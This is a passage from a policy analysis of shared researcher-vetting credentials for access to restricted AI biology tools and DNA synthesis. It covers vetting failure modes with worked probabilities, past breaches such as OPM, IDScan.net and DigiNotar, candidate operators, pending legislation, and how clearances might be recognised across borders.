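A shared warning list spreads one company's refusals, and a shared credential spreads one issuer's approvals. If several providers rely on the same issuer, its failures become theirs too. Four kinds of failure need separate treatment, because a remedy for one can do nothing for another or even make it worse:

- **Wrong approval:** the issuer believes an impostor such as Keane, and every provider then accepts him.
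- **Stolen files:** someone copies the passports, project plans and background checks that the issuer collected.
- **Forged credentials:** a hacker or corrupt employee uses the issuer's signing key to make credentials for people nobody has vetted.
- **Outage:** the issuer's systems stop working, and honest researchers lose access.

### One impostor and five AI developers

Suppose Keane has a 5% chance of passing any one check. Assume for now that the checks are independent, so passing one makes him no more likely to pass another. If he applies to five AI developers that each do their own vetting, the chance that at least one approves him is:

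1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

If the five share a check, his chance of getting into at least one falls to 5%, but passing the check gets him into all five. The average number of approvals is 0.25 either way (5 × 0.05).

That is a good tradeoff for most purposes. The five developers sell similar products, so an attacker who already has one capable language model gains little from four more. The extra models would help him if he wanted to spread his requests so thinly that no developer noticed a pattern.

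### An attacker who needs a model and a gene

The answer changes if Keane needs two different things, say a language model to plan his work and a DNA order to carry it out. With one developer and one synthesis company checking him separately, his chance of getting both is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

With one shared check it is 5%, or 20 times as high. Sharing therefore helps when providers are substitutes for one another, but hurts when someone must get past each of them in turn.

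A real attacker can try several developers and several synthesis companies. If there are five of each, and all ten vet separately with a 5% chance of approving him, his chance of being approved by at least one of each is 22.6% × 22.6%, or 5.1%. One check shared by all ten would give him a 5% chance. In this example, the present system's extra barrier adds almost no protection because he has so many attempts at each stage.

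A better arrangement would be one shared check for the AI developers and a different one for the synthesis companies. His chance would then be 0.25%, and Hallam would go through vetting twice instead of up to ten times.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Real checks are not independent. A developer and a synthesis company may both ask for a letter from the same biosafety officer, and a forgery that fools one reviewer will often fool the next. Suppose 2.5% of impostors have documents good enough to deceive every reviewer, and the rest have an independent chance of about 2.6% of passing each check. The overall pass rate for impostors at each check is still 5%.

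| Vetting | At least one of five developers approves him | He gets a model and a gene, with one provider of each |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks, independent mistakes | 22.6% | 0.25% |
| Separate checks, partly shared mistakes | 14.4% | 2.6% |
| One shared check of the same quality | 5% | 5% |
| One shared check that stops 99% of impostors | 1% | 1% |

If two checks share some of their mistakes, the second only halves an impostor's chance of getting through, rather than cutting it to a twentieth. To match two fully independent checks, a shared body would have to let in no more than one impostor in 400. To match two checks that share some mistakes, it would only have to let in about half as many impostors as a single provider does. Full-time reviewers who phone biosafety officers could plausibly manage that.

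Nobody has published the real pass rates or how closely they are correlated across providers. Providers could find out by having testers send the same invented applications to several of them and counting how often they make the same mistake. Until then, it would be unwise to assume that a second review of the same documents adds much security, or that a central review can replace a second review based on different evidence.

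### Why a registry would attract thieves

A registry of vetted biologists would show who knows how to work with dangerous viruses, where they work and what they are trying to do. A foreign intelligence service could use it to decide whom to recruit or blackmail.

The closest precedent is the theft of background investigation records from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which held them for much of the federal government. OPM discovered the theft in June 2015. According to its *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, hackers took the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people, some 1.8 million of whom had never applied for an investigation and were mostly applicants' spouses or partners. About 5.6 million records included fingerprints, and some contained investigators' interview notes. Applicants' forms also covered health, criminal and financial history. In a related incident, hackers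 stole the personnel data of 4.2 million current and former federal employees.

CBS News reports that OPM's director resigned and that a congressional investigation blamed the agency for leaving the data insecure despite years of warnings. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) describes a $20 million contract to protect the 4.2 million employees against identity theft. Congress later required ten years of such protection for victims. This protection helps victims if criminals misuse their Social Security numbers, but victims cannot replace their fingerprints.

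The damage to intelligence work may have been greater. DW's *CIA withdraws officers from Beijing* (2015), citing *The Washington Post*, says that the CIA pulled officers out of the US embassy in Beijing after the theft. American officials blamed China, which denied responsibility. The reported worry was that China could compare the embassy's staff with the State Department's background checks and suspect anyone without a file of being a spy, so the theft may have endangered people whose own records were not stolen.

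A researcher registry would be far smaller than OPM's files, but everyone in it would be of interest to a thief looking for virologists. In OPM's files, that thief would have had to search through the records of millions of clerks and soldiers.

### The theft from IDScan.net

Even a registry with excellent security could lose files through a supplier. IDScan.net checks identity documents for other companies, and a registry might hire a service like this for its first step. Its *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) says an intruder had access to part of its cloud systems from 4 April to 2 September 2026. The information at risk includes names, dates of birth, and driving licence and passport numbers.

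The company learned of the problem around 1 September, just after a criminal website began selling scans of driving licences. The site claimed to have more than 153 million, and KrebsOnSecurity (2026) found its search results consistent with that figure. The results included the licences of the US defence secretary and an assistant director of the FBI. *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that an official filing lists 13 million people. Some people probably appear more than once, but the two figures would agree only if people averaged nearly 12 scans each, so they may not count the same thing.

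The journalist Brian Krebs found a scan of his licence on the site, dated June 2025, when he had hired a car. If the scan came from IDScan.net and the company has dated the intrusion correctly, the company had kept the image for at least nine months after anyone needed it. The sellers claimed to have been copying data for over a year, which would mean the intrusion began earlier than the company found.

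Such losses are common. Security Affairs' *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* repeats a count in which 41 of 88 incidents exposed documents, selfies, fingerprints or other biometric data. The count includes a reported exposure at IDMerit, which the company disputes, according to Biometric Update's *IDMerit disputes report of 1B records exposed in unsecured ID verification database*.

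These breaches are partly a reason to share vetting. At present Hallam may have to send her passport to every provider. If five providers held it and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 4.9%. With a single registry that was equally secure, the chance would be 1%, though a breach there would expose every researcher at once. Hallam would be worse off only if the registry were more than about five times as likely to be breached as an ordinary provider, which is possible because intelligence services would try harder to get into it.

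Weak systems can also expose valuable documents. Schneier on Security's *One Million Passports Leaked Online* (2026) describes a leak from an identity-checking system for cannabis dispensaries. The safety of a passport depends on the least careful business that keeps a copy, and that could easily be a small host of biological tools.

### DigiNotar and the forged certificates

In June 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and made website certificates in the names of Google and others. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that investigators from the security firm Fox-IT counted 531 fraudulent certificates for 344 domain names, and that the break-in went unnoticed for more than a month. Browsers accepted the forgeries because DigiNotar's own systems had signed them.

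Someone used the forged Google certificate to spy on users in Iran. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reports that browsers at Iranian internet addresses had sent DigiNotar about 300,000 live status queries. In this case, the queries' lack of privacy helped investigators estimate the number of victims.

An independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year against a European standard for certificate authorities. The audits did not prevent the break-in, so an audited researcher registry could fail in the same way.

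SecurityWeek reports Fox-IT's final finding that the intruder had controlled all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers and altered the logs. According to De Tomas Colatin, in *DigiNotar (2011)*, the companies that had trusted DigiNotar blacklisted all its certificates, including the genuine ones, because nobody could be sure of having found every forgery. Dutch government websites used some of the genuine certificates, so blacklisting them caused an outage. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy that September. The Register's *DigiNotar goes titsup* (2011) blames the company's secrecy about the attack as much as the attack itself.

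A researcher registry in the same position would have to cancel Hallam's credential along with the forged ones. If it had signed credentials for 20,000 people, all of them might need new ones at once. Reissuing could be quick if the registry still had reliable records of who had passed its review. If the intruder had altered those too, reviewers would have to vet everyone again.

The forgery became public because Google's Chrome browser, which had its own list of the certificate authorities that could vouch for Google's sites, warned a user in Iran. A provider could similarly record which issuers may vouch for which institutions. If a credential naming Hallam's university came from an issuer the university had never used, the provider would have a reason to call.

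### When nobody can log in

An outage is the least dangerous of the four failures and probably the most frequent. On 31 August 2026, a mistake in an authentication configuration shared by several Microsoft 365 services disrupted Outlook, Teams and OneDrive at the same time, according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft 365 Down?*. About 43 hours passed before Microsoft reported stable availability above 99%, and some users still had trouble then.

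A second case involves researchers directly. Many universities use OpenAthens to let staff log in to journals and databases. On 20 October 2026, a fault at OpenAthens's cloud provider stopped users from logging in. Pingoru's *OpenAthens* (2026), a page on an outage-tracking site, lists the login system and 15 other components as affected.

Losing a protein design tool for a day would annoy Hallam but do little harm. During an epidemic, it could delay a vaccine, and all the laboratories working on that vaccine could lose access at the same time. Saved copies of the status list, described earlier, would keep existing credentials working for a while, but they would not help a scientist who had just joined the response and needed a new credential that morning. The issuer and providers should agree in advance on an emergency procedure, perhaps a telephone call to a named official at her institution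 followed by one day of access.

### Which remedies work against which failures

| Remedy | Wrong approval | Stolen files | Forged credentials | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several issuers | Worse if impostors can try each one | Fewer files lost in each breach | Fewer credentials to cancel | Helps if their systems are separate |
| Local checking by the provider | Helps if it uses different evidence | Worse if providers keep copies | Helps | Gives an alternative route |
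| Split signing keys | No effect | No effect | Helps | Slightly worse |
| Minimal storage | Can make investigation harder | Helps most | No effect | No effect |
| Independent check at DNA synthesis | Helps most when the attacker needs DNA | No effect | Helps | Lets some orders continue |
| Continued monitoring | Limits the harm | No effect | May reveal misuse | No effect |

**Several issuers** would limit the damage from a breach or outage, but could also give an applicant more chances to get a credential. If five issuers each served a fifth of researchers, a breach or outage at one would leave 80% of researchers unaffected. But if Keane could apply to all five, he would have a 22.6% chance of getting a credential that every provider accepts. He would get repeated attempts, as with separate checks, and a single success would work everywhere, as with shared vetting.

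The scheme could avoid this by assigning each institution to one issuer, so that anyone claiming to work at Hallam's university would have to apply to the same issuer. Keane could still claim a different employer each time, so the issuers should also compare applications. They should avoid sharing suppliers too. The Hacker News' *When Cloud Outages Ripple Across the Internet* (2026) points out that a login service that is running normally can still be unusable if the cloud database or network it depends on has failed. Five issuers that rent from the same cloud company could all fail at once.

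**Local checking** means the provider confirms at least one fact itself. It might find the biosafety officer's number on the university's website and call, which would have exposed Keane's letter. Doing this for every applicant would bring back the repeated work that credentials are meant to remove, so providers should reserve it for the riskiest requests. They need to record only that they called and what the officer said.

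**A split signing key** requires several parties to approve each signature, like the threshold opening described earlier. If signing required any three of five parties, one corrupt employee could not create a credential alone. DigiNotar's intruder controlled all eight servers, so dividing a key among them would not have stopped him. The parties would need separate systems and administrators, and each should check the application's record before signing. Even then, three honest signers would approve Keane's credential if they all relied on his forged letter.

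Forgery is also easier to detect if the issuer notifies each university of every credential that names it. Hallam's university would then be told about an employee it has no record of. Website certificates are listed publicly, so site owners can look up those that name their sites. But a public list of vetted biologists would help thieves choose targets, so the notices to universities should be private.

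**Minimal storage** is the best protection against theft, because nobody can steal a file the issuer has deleted. Biometric Update's *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale* predicts that the breach will renew debate about replacing stored images with coded records of the check's result. A registry could delete Hallam's passport scan within days and keep only "passport checked on 4 March, IAL2". Privacy-preserving proofs keep her file from providers, but the issuer still has to see it first.

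Project documents are harder to discard. If Keane's letter turned out to be false, investigators would want to see it, and the registry might need it to show that its review was careful. As a compromise, the registry could encrypt these documents, keep them on a system with no internet connection, and delete them a fixed time after the credential expires. Reviewers would wait longer for old files, but an intruder in the registry's everyday systems would not find years of research plans.

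**An independent check at DNA synthesis** restores the second barrier. The synthesis company could accept the credential as proof of Hallam's identity and employment, then decide for itself whether her project justifies ordering the gene. If this review stops nine out of ten impostors who hold a valid credential, Keane's chance of getting both a model and a gene falls from 5% to 0.5%. But the company has to use evidence the issuer did not. If its reviewer only rereads the same letter, the improvement could be close to zero.

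This check also works against someone with a forged credential, and the company can keep running it when the registry is offline. It does nothing to stop an attacker who never orders DNA, and little to stop one who makes it on a benchtop synthesiser, unless the machine runs its own checks.

**Continued monitoring** covers some of the remaining cases, because an AI developer can see users move away from their approved project no matter who approved them. If monitoring stopped half of the impostors before they learned anything useful, it would help as much as halving the original check's error rate. It would also catch some genuine researchers who turned bad after approval, whom the arithmetic above leaves out. A developer that relaxed its monitoring because a trusted registry had done the vetting could lose more security than the registry added.

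## Who should run a common vetting body?

Most of the software for a shared credential already exists, but nobody is responsible for running it. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, by RAND researchers Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), describes the same problem in a neighbouring field. The researchers propose that design tools keep a signed record of how each sequence was designed, so that a synthesis company could trace an order back to its origin. They consider the technology mature but see three more serious obstacles: no governance structure exists to operate the shared infrastructure, the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and few institutions can review the records and act on them. They advise policymakers to commission a governance design before investing further in the technology.

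A researcher registry would face the same obstacles, and it would also have to judge people. Its operator should do well on eight criteria: access to criminal and intelligence records, biological expertise, independence from sales, security, speed, funding, acceptance by scientists, and accountability for refusals.

Among these tests, independence from the companies that pay the operator and trust among scientists should carry more weight than access to criminal records or security expertise, because they are much harder to acquire. An operator that cannot search criminal records could ask an agency for a yes-or-no answer, and it could hire security engineers.

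### A government agency

Only a government can search the FBI's classified files, and a government agency usually owes a refused applicant a fair procedure. NIST, a US agency, also has relevant experience. Its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes monthly tests of DNA companies' screening, which the agency has run since August 2025 with IBBIS (a biosecurity non-profit), the research organisation MITRE, and SecureDNA. Each test has 1,000 sequences, including 200 that a company should flag and 200 that it should not. By July 2026 the median company was catching 96.75% of the sequences it should flag, just above the pass mark of 95%.

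NIST has also tested companies by ordering pieces of viral genomes, including smallpox virus, for its own research. Companies filled three of the 12 orders without asking questions. According to NIST, the companies either did not screen the orders, judged the sequences safe, or recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. NIST is now exploring whether its digital identity guidelines could help companies verify customers.

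On 5 November 2026 the White House published its overdue screening policy, which gives NIST a larger role. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, federally funded life scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers, who must verify their customers. NIST will write the standards and test the suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. The government will supervise vetting, but each supplier will remain responsible for checking its own customers, and NTI mentions no shared credential.

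Money and speed are weaknesses. The policy came 15 months late, and NIST's duties under it depend on available funding. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy said that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*.

The strongest objection to a government-run registry is that the government might use it for other purposes. When a government wanted to cut off foreign users of Claude in June 2026, it had to order Anthropic to do so. An agency that issued researchers' credentials could suspend those credentials itself. Scientists who already worry that they will lose funding because of their research interests would have good reason to tell such an agency as little as possible.

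### An industry consortium

Companies can move faster than governments. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes how DNA synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members adopted a common protocol for screening sequences and customers, keeping records and alerting the authorities to worrying orders. American federal grantees will not have a policy with comparable duties and real penalties until 2027. Companies are also more likely to use a service they helped design, as banks did with Swift's registry.

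However, a consortium's members make money from the people it would vet, so strict vetting would lose them sales, perhaps to companies outside the consortium. Mehta and Hopkins list regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the body meant to supervise it, among the risks for American screening policy. A consortium that vetted its members' customers would be under industry control from the start.

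The record of self-policing is also mixed. IFP describes a 2025 study suggesting that many synthesis companies shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening, though other experts disputed its methods. The IFP guide says that unpublished tests support the general conclusion, but it was written by people who worked on one of those tests, and outsiders cannot check the results. Under the previous US framework, from 2024, companies only had to declare that they screened, and later tests found that some of them screened badly.

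A consortium would be even more awkward for AI developers. There are only a few leading developers, and they compete for the same pharmaceutical customers. Joint decisions about whom to serve could also break competition law.

### An independent non-profit

IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, is the obvious candidate. It is based in Geneva, grew out of work by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and offers free software for screening DNA orders. IFP reports that IBBIS and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium are drafting a minimum standard for the customer information companies should collect and verify, and that governments could then adopt the standard. IBBIS therefore already works with both companies and agencies, but none of these projects involves deciding whether a particular researcher should get access.

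A non-profit would not sell DNA or award grants. It could appoint directors from several countries and review independent scientists directly. Let's Encrypt has shown that a non-profit can run an essential credential service on a very large scale, although a biosecurity registry could not automate its checks as Let's Encrypt does.

Staffing would be difficult. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on DNA synthesis security. A registry that spent two hours a year reviewing each of 10,000 researchers would need about 12 full-time reviewers, equal to roughly a quarter of the field's current workforce.

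The registry's funders could also compromise its independence. Grants run out, and if fees from AI developers replaced them, the registry would depend on the companies it is meant to be independent of. Philanthropic funders can have conflicts of interest too. Sentinel Bio, which supports work on a shared credential, also helped fund Fourth Eon, whose screening software DNA companies might buy. This isn't improper, but an operator with such a funder should disclose the connection.

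### A federation of universities

Universities could also keep vetting their own researchers but agree on common rules, so that a provider could trust all the member universities at once. This vetting federation could build on InCommon, an existing federation that lets staff at American universities use their university login for many outside services. Hallam's colleagues and biosafety committee know her work, and her file could stay at her university instead of joining a central collection that would attract thieves.

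The November policy gives American universities a strong reason to be careful. According to NTI, one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, and violators can lose eligibility for federal funding for up to five years. But the same threat could lead a university to refuse anyone whose work looked unusual.

Universities also have a conflict of interest, because they want their leading virologists to win grants. And they may not have time for more vetting. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the new policy to create a huge amount of work for biosafety officers, according to 王. To keep standards consistent, members could review a random sample of one another's approvals. Scientists outside universities would still need another way to be vetted.

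### Dividing the work

The table gives a rough judgement of each candidate.

| Test | Government agency | Industry consortium | Independent non-profit | University federation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal and intelligence records | Good, if the law allows it | Commercial checks only | Commercial checks only | Commercial checks only |
| Biological expertise | Good in some agencies | Strong on sequences | Good, but few people | Strong, but uneven |
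| Independence from sales | Strong | Weak | Depends on funders | Fair |
| Security | Mixed record; attractive target | Varies | Limited budget | Files dispersed; many weak points |
| Speed | Slow | Fast | Fast while small | Varies |
| Funding | Uncertain budgets | Membership fees | Grants or fees | Existing staff, already busy |
| Acceptance by scientists | Divided | Doubtful | Probably the best | Good for insiders |
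| Accountability for refusals | Legal duties, but possibly secret evidence | Its own rules | Its own rules | Employment procedures |

No candidate does well on all eight, so dividing the work makes sense. Hallam's university could confirm her job and biosafety approval. A non-profit could review her project and issue the credential. For applicants without a university, it could also gather the evidence itself. A government agency could supply the result of a background check and test the non-profit with fake applicants. Each AI developer or synthesis company would then decide what to let her do.

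Every handover takes time and lets one party blame another, so the non-profit, which signs the credential, should be responsible for the whole decision. A government might reasonably make the decision instead for the few tools that could help cause a catastrophe, since intelligence records matter more there and fewer researchers would have to accept the intrusion.

### What authority would the law supply?

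A private registry could start work without a special law, but it would need one to access government records, require companies to take part, or gain protection from lawsuits.

The main American proposal is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S.3741), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA or synthesis machines in the United States. These companies would have to verify each customer's identity and legitimacy, and would face audits and test orders at random intervals. A company that failed could lose its certified status after a grace period to fix the problem. A company that broke the screening rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages.

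The bill does not cover AI developers, and it does not provide for shared vetting or a researcher credential, though two provisions come close. Commerce could designate an independent organisation to run a system for detecting split orders, and that organisation might later take on vetting. Companies could also offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a record of legitimacy. Because the bill leaves the details to regulation, Commerce might let a shared credential count towards the customer check, but the bill does not require this.

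Senator Cotton's office lists the synthesis companies Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among the bill's supporters. Both already screen orders, so a law requiring their competitors to do the same would help them commercially as well as improve security. According to Hindustan Times, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers. In the passage the newspaper quotes, the signatories ask for checks by DNA companies and makers of synthesis machines, not by AI developers.

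A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI, which described both bills as pending in mid-November, wants Congress to merge them and pass the result early in its next term. Both bills will lapse if they haven't passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

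The European Commission proposed the European Biotech Act in December 2025. IFP calls it a largely deregulatory package that makes an exception for DNA synthesis screening. It would require sellers of certain high-risk products, including synthetic DNA, to check that their customers have a legitimate need for them. The duty would fall on each seller, and the proposal does not appear to create a common vetting body or a credential. As of December 2026, the European Parliament and the member states do not seem to have agreed on a text yet.

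### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which might seem a natural choice to run shared vetting. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reproduces what appears to be the government's announcement. The lab will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money and a scientific advisory committee. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, access to its models and technical support.

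The lab will begin by working on the early detection of biological threats and the development of vaccines and treatments. AI companies will give it trusted access for this work, but the announcement gives it no role in vetting other users. This could change, since Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* noted that further details of the lab's remit had yet to emerge.

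The lab's funding would be poorly suited to a vetting body. Model credits can support research that uses the models, but they cannot pay a reviewer's salary. Much of the lab's support would also come from two of the companies that would rely on its decisions.

Its legal form is more promising. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees a pattern of the UK government creating AI institutions outside its existing departments. A vetting body set up this way could have public money and close ties to the security services while keeping researchers' files away from ministers, if its founding documents required it.

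### Removing a bad issuer

If there are several issuers, someone has to be able to expel a careless one. On the web, browser makers do this. A certificate authority is useful only if browsers accept its certificates, so a browser maker can put it out of business without going to court.

In March 2017 Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting certificates from Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities. Symantec had let partner companies issue certificates without supervising them properly. Google put the number of suspect certificates at 30,000 or more, while Symantec admitted to 127 and called Google's claims exaggerated. Symantec had issued so many certificates that rejecting them all at once would have broken many sites, so Google withdrew trust in stages until October 2018. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert in the meantime.

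Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from Entrust in November 2024, after the company had repeatedly broken the rules for certificate authorities and been slow to revoke faulty certificates. Google said Entrust had also failed to keep its promises to improve. Chrome continued to accept existing Entrust certificates until they expired, which gave websites time to switch.

Providers could treat a bad issuer of researcher credentials in the same way, but the ban should depend on when the issuer last reviewed a researcher's project. If Hallam's credential renewed itself every week, a ban on new credentials would cut her off within days. Providers could keep accepting reviews from before the issuer's standards slipped, while other issuers repeated later reviews, starting with researchers who used the riskiest tools. If attackers had compromised the issuer's systems, as they did DigiNotar's,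 and stolen its signing key, providers would have to reject all its credentials at once.

AI developers may be worse at policing issuers than browser makers are. A browser maker gains little from a lax certificate authority and may lose users' trust by accepting one. An AI developer gains a paying customer each time an issuer approves someone, so it might tolerate a lax issuer and complain about a strict one. Browser makers can have conflicts of interest too. Google, for example, runs a certificate authority that competes with those it judges. Providers should agree in advance on the grounds for removing an issuer, and an outside tester should supply the evidence.

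### A minimum constitution

Whoever runs the registry, its founding rules should include at least these:

1. The registry publishes its criteria and the evidence it accepts, but keeps its methods for spotting forgeries private.
2. Every refused applicant gets specific reasons.
3. She can correct the record and appeal to someone who had no part in the decision.
4. Outside auditors inspect the registry's files and send it fake applicants without warning.
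5. No provider controls the board or supplies more than a fifth of the budget, and the registry charges the same fee whether it approves or refuses.
6. Reviewers withdraw from cases involving collaborators or rivals.
7. The registry publishes its waiting times and estimated error rates every year.

If the registry refuses Hallam because nobody could reach her biosafety officer, it should tell her which fact it could not confirm and what would settle it. "Insufficient evidence" would leave her guessing. A similar letter to Keane would reveal that the registry telephones people, but he would probably have guessed that. The registry should not tell him which detail exposed his forgery.

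A second reviewer could settle most missing-document cases within ten working days. Disputes over whether a project justifies the risk need more thought, so a panel of two biologists and a lawyer from outside the registry could decide them within 30 days. If Hallam is renewing a credential, she should keep her online access to lower-risk tools while she waits, unless the registry has evidence that she deceived it. During an epidemic, the panel should be able to hear an urgent appeal within a day.

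Secret evidence is harder to handle fairly. If a government check comes back negative and the agency won't explain why, neither Hallam nor the registry can answer it. British courts sometimes use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret material and argue for the person it concerns. The registry could not arrange this alone, so any law that gives it access to intelligence checks should provide for something similar.

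The number of successful appeals is a poor guide to how many refusals were wrong, because many people never appeal. The four failed appeals in the select agent programme, for example, are little evidence about the people it refused who did not appeal. A registry should ask outsiders to review a random sample of its refusals. If it refused 300 people and the outsiders would have approved 15 of the 60 they reviewed, about 75 of the 300 refusals were probably mistakes.

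Wrong approvals are rarer and take much more testing to measure. If auditors sent 100 fake applicants and the registry caught them all, its true error rate could still be about 3%. In the earlier example, two independent checks would let in one impostor in 400. To show with 95% confidence that it did at least as well, the registry would have to catch about 1,200 fake applicants in a row. At two hours each, those reviews would take 2,400 hours, so a new registry would need several years to build up the evidence. Until then, providers would have good reason to keep their own checks for the most dangerous requests.

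## Could one country's credential be accepted in another?

Suppose Esther Njoroge, a virologist in Nairobi, is developing a vaccine against Rift Valley fever, a livestock disease that also infects people. She wants to use a restricted language model from a US developer and to order a viral gene from a DNA synthesis company in Europe. A Kenyan registry has vetted her and signed her credential. Before either company can rely on it, three conditions have to hold:

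- **Technical compatibility:** the company's software can read the credential and check its signature.
- **Equivalence:** the registry's checks were as strong as those the company would have made.
- **Legal permission:** the law allows the company to give her the model or the gene.

Technical compatibility is the easiest requirement to meet. If the registry uses the W3C format and the developer has the registry's public key, checking a Kenyan signature is no harder than checking an American one. But the signature would still be valid if the registry had accepted a photocopied passport and the developer required IAL2. Even if the identity checks were identical, US law could forbid the developer from serving the researcher.

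### Pathogen clearances in three countries

Governments do not seem to issue credentials for biological AI yet. The closest thing many foreign researchers could offer is permission to work with dangerous pathogens, which Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom each control differently.

Canada grants clearance to individuals. Under the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2015), the health minister checks an applicant's criminal record, police intelligence, security service information and credit. The minister also considers whether someone could induce the applicant to help with a dangerous act, which may be one reason for the credit check. The Government of Canada's *Biosecurity* page describes the clearance as portable between organisations, but each laboratory must endorse the holder before she can enter. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada, the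 endorsement confirms that she needs access to a specific zone.

Australia also checks individuals but leaves the decision about access to the employer. Australian CDC's *SSBA* (2026) fact sheet describes a criminal history check and a search for links to terrorism and other political violence. A new employer can reuse the result with the researcher's consent, but must still authorise her itself because training differs between organisations.

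The UK's *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* puts the main duties on the laboratory's occupier, who must notify the government before keeping a listed pathogen. The occupier must also give the police, on request, the name, birth date, address and nationality of everyone with access. The government can then order the occupier to keep someone out on national security grounds, and that person can appeal to a special commission.

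| | Canada | Australia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | People with unsupervised access to listed agents | People with access to the most dangerous (Tier 1) agents; recommended for Tier 2 | Laboratories, which must list staff if the police ask |
| What the government checks | Criminal, police, security service and credit records | Relevant offences; links to violent groups | Not specified in the Act |
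| How long it lasts | Up to five years | Two years | No fixed period |
| What a new employer does | Endorses the holder | Obtains the result and authorises her | Adds her to its list, then normally waits 30 days |

A US developer could infer from a Canadian clearance that the government had searched records most companies cannot see and found no undue risk, but not that the holder still had a job or a legitimate project. The developer might also miss a later revocation, because the minister has to notify only the laboratories that endorsed the holder.

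A US company could more easily misread an Australian result, because "eligible" doesn't always mean a clean record. AusCheck's *Apply for a National Health Security (NHS) background check* explains that someone can be "eligible" with one or two relevant offences in the past ten years, provided that none led to a prison sentence. Someone with three or more such offences gets a "qualified" result, and an employer may still let them work with pathogens. Australians with certain higher security clearances are exempt from the check, so some of the most thoroughly vetted scientists would have no result to show.

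The Act does not give British researchers a certificate. If a researcher's laboratory confirmed that she worked with listed pathogens, the developer could infer that the police were entitled to ask for her name and that the laboratory knew of no order excluding her, but not whether anyone had looked at her record. The laboratory might vet its staff thoroughly for its own reasons, but the developer would have to ask whether it did.

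Like the US security risk assessment, these controls follow the pathogen, so they miss most people who only design proteins on a computer.

Under Canada's rules, a foreign refusal can also count for more than a foreign approval. The minister must consider whether another country has refused, suspended or revoked an equivalent clearance, and why. A foreign clearance in good standing is not one of the listed factors, although the minister may consider other relevant information. Considering the reason for a refusal is a good safeguard, because a refusal over a missing form should not count against Njoroge in other countries.

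### How EU countries recognise one another's electronic identities

The EU's eIDAS regulation lets people use their national electronic identity in other member states. It defines three assurance levels: low, substantial and high. If a Belgian public service requires the substantial level for online access, it must accept a recognised Estonian identity at that level or above, and doesn't have to study Estonia's procedures first.

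A country describes its scheme to other governments at least six months before formally notifying the European Commission, which gives their experts time to review it. Once the Commission publishes the scheme, public services have up to a year to start accepting it. If the scheme is breached, the country must suspend cross-border use of the affected part, and withdraw that part if it cannot fix the problem within three months.

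The EU adopted the regulation in July 2014, and recognition became compulsory in September 2018, but use still grew slowly. The Commission reported in 2021 that 14 member states had notified a scheme and that only 14% of key public service providers allowed people to log in with a foreign electronic identity. The regulation didn't require private companies to accept foreign identities, so it would not have helped Njoroge with a synthesis company even if she had been Estonian.

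A major reason the model works is that countries only have to accept each other's proof of identity. A Belgian office that accepts an Estonian's identity still decides for itself whether she qualifies for a service. Researcher credentials could use the same kind of scale for identity, but none exists for judging whether a vaccine project is legitimate.

### How customs authorities recognise trusted traders

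Customs agreements come closer to that harder problem, because under them one country accepts the judgement of another's inspectors. A trusted trader programme gives a company faster treatment at the border if officials are satisfied with its security. The United States started its programme in November 2001, and the EU started its own in January 2008. In May 2012 they agreed to recognise each other's approved companies, and the arrangement took full effect in early 2013.

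Officials first compared the two sets of requirements. They then visited companies together to see whether inspectors on both sides applied them to the same standard. Each side can still suspend benefits for the other's companies, but must explain why. Recognition lowers a shipment's risk rating, but customs officers can still open the container.

Two researcher registries could do something similar by reviewing the same applications separately and comparing their decisions. This might reveal differences that don't appear in their written rules, such as one registry phoning every biosafety officer while the other accepts the letter without calling. They could also send each other fake applicants to test their vetting. Synthesis companies would still screen sequences, much as customs officers can still inspect containers.

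Separate agreements between pairs of countries become unmanageable as more countries join. Twenty countries would need 190 agreements, whereas a common standard would need 20 reviews, one for each country. It would probably be best to use a common scale for identity, as eIDAS does, and joint testing for project reviews, as in customs.

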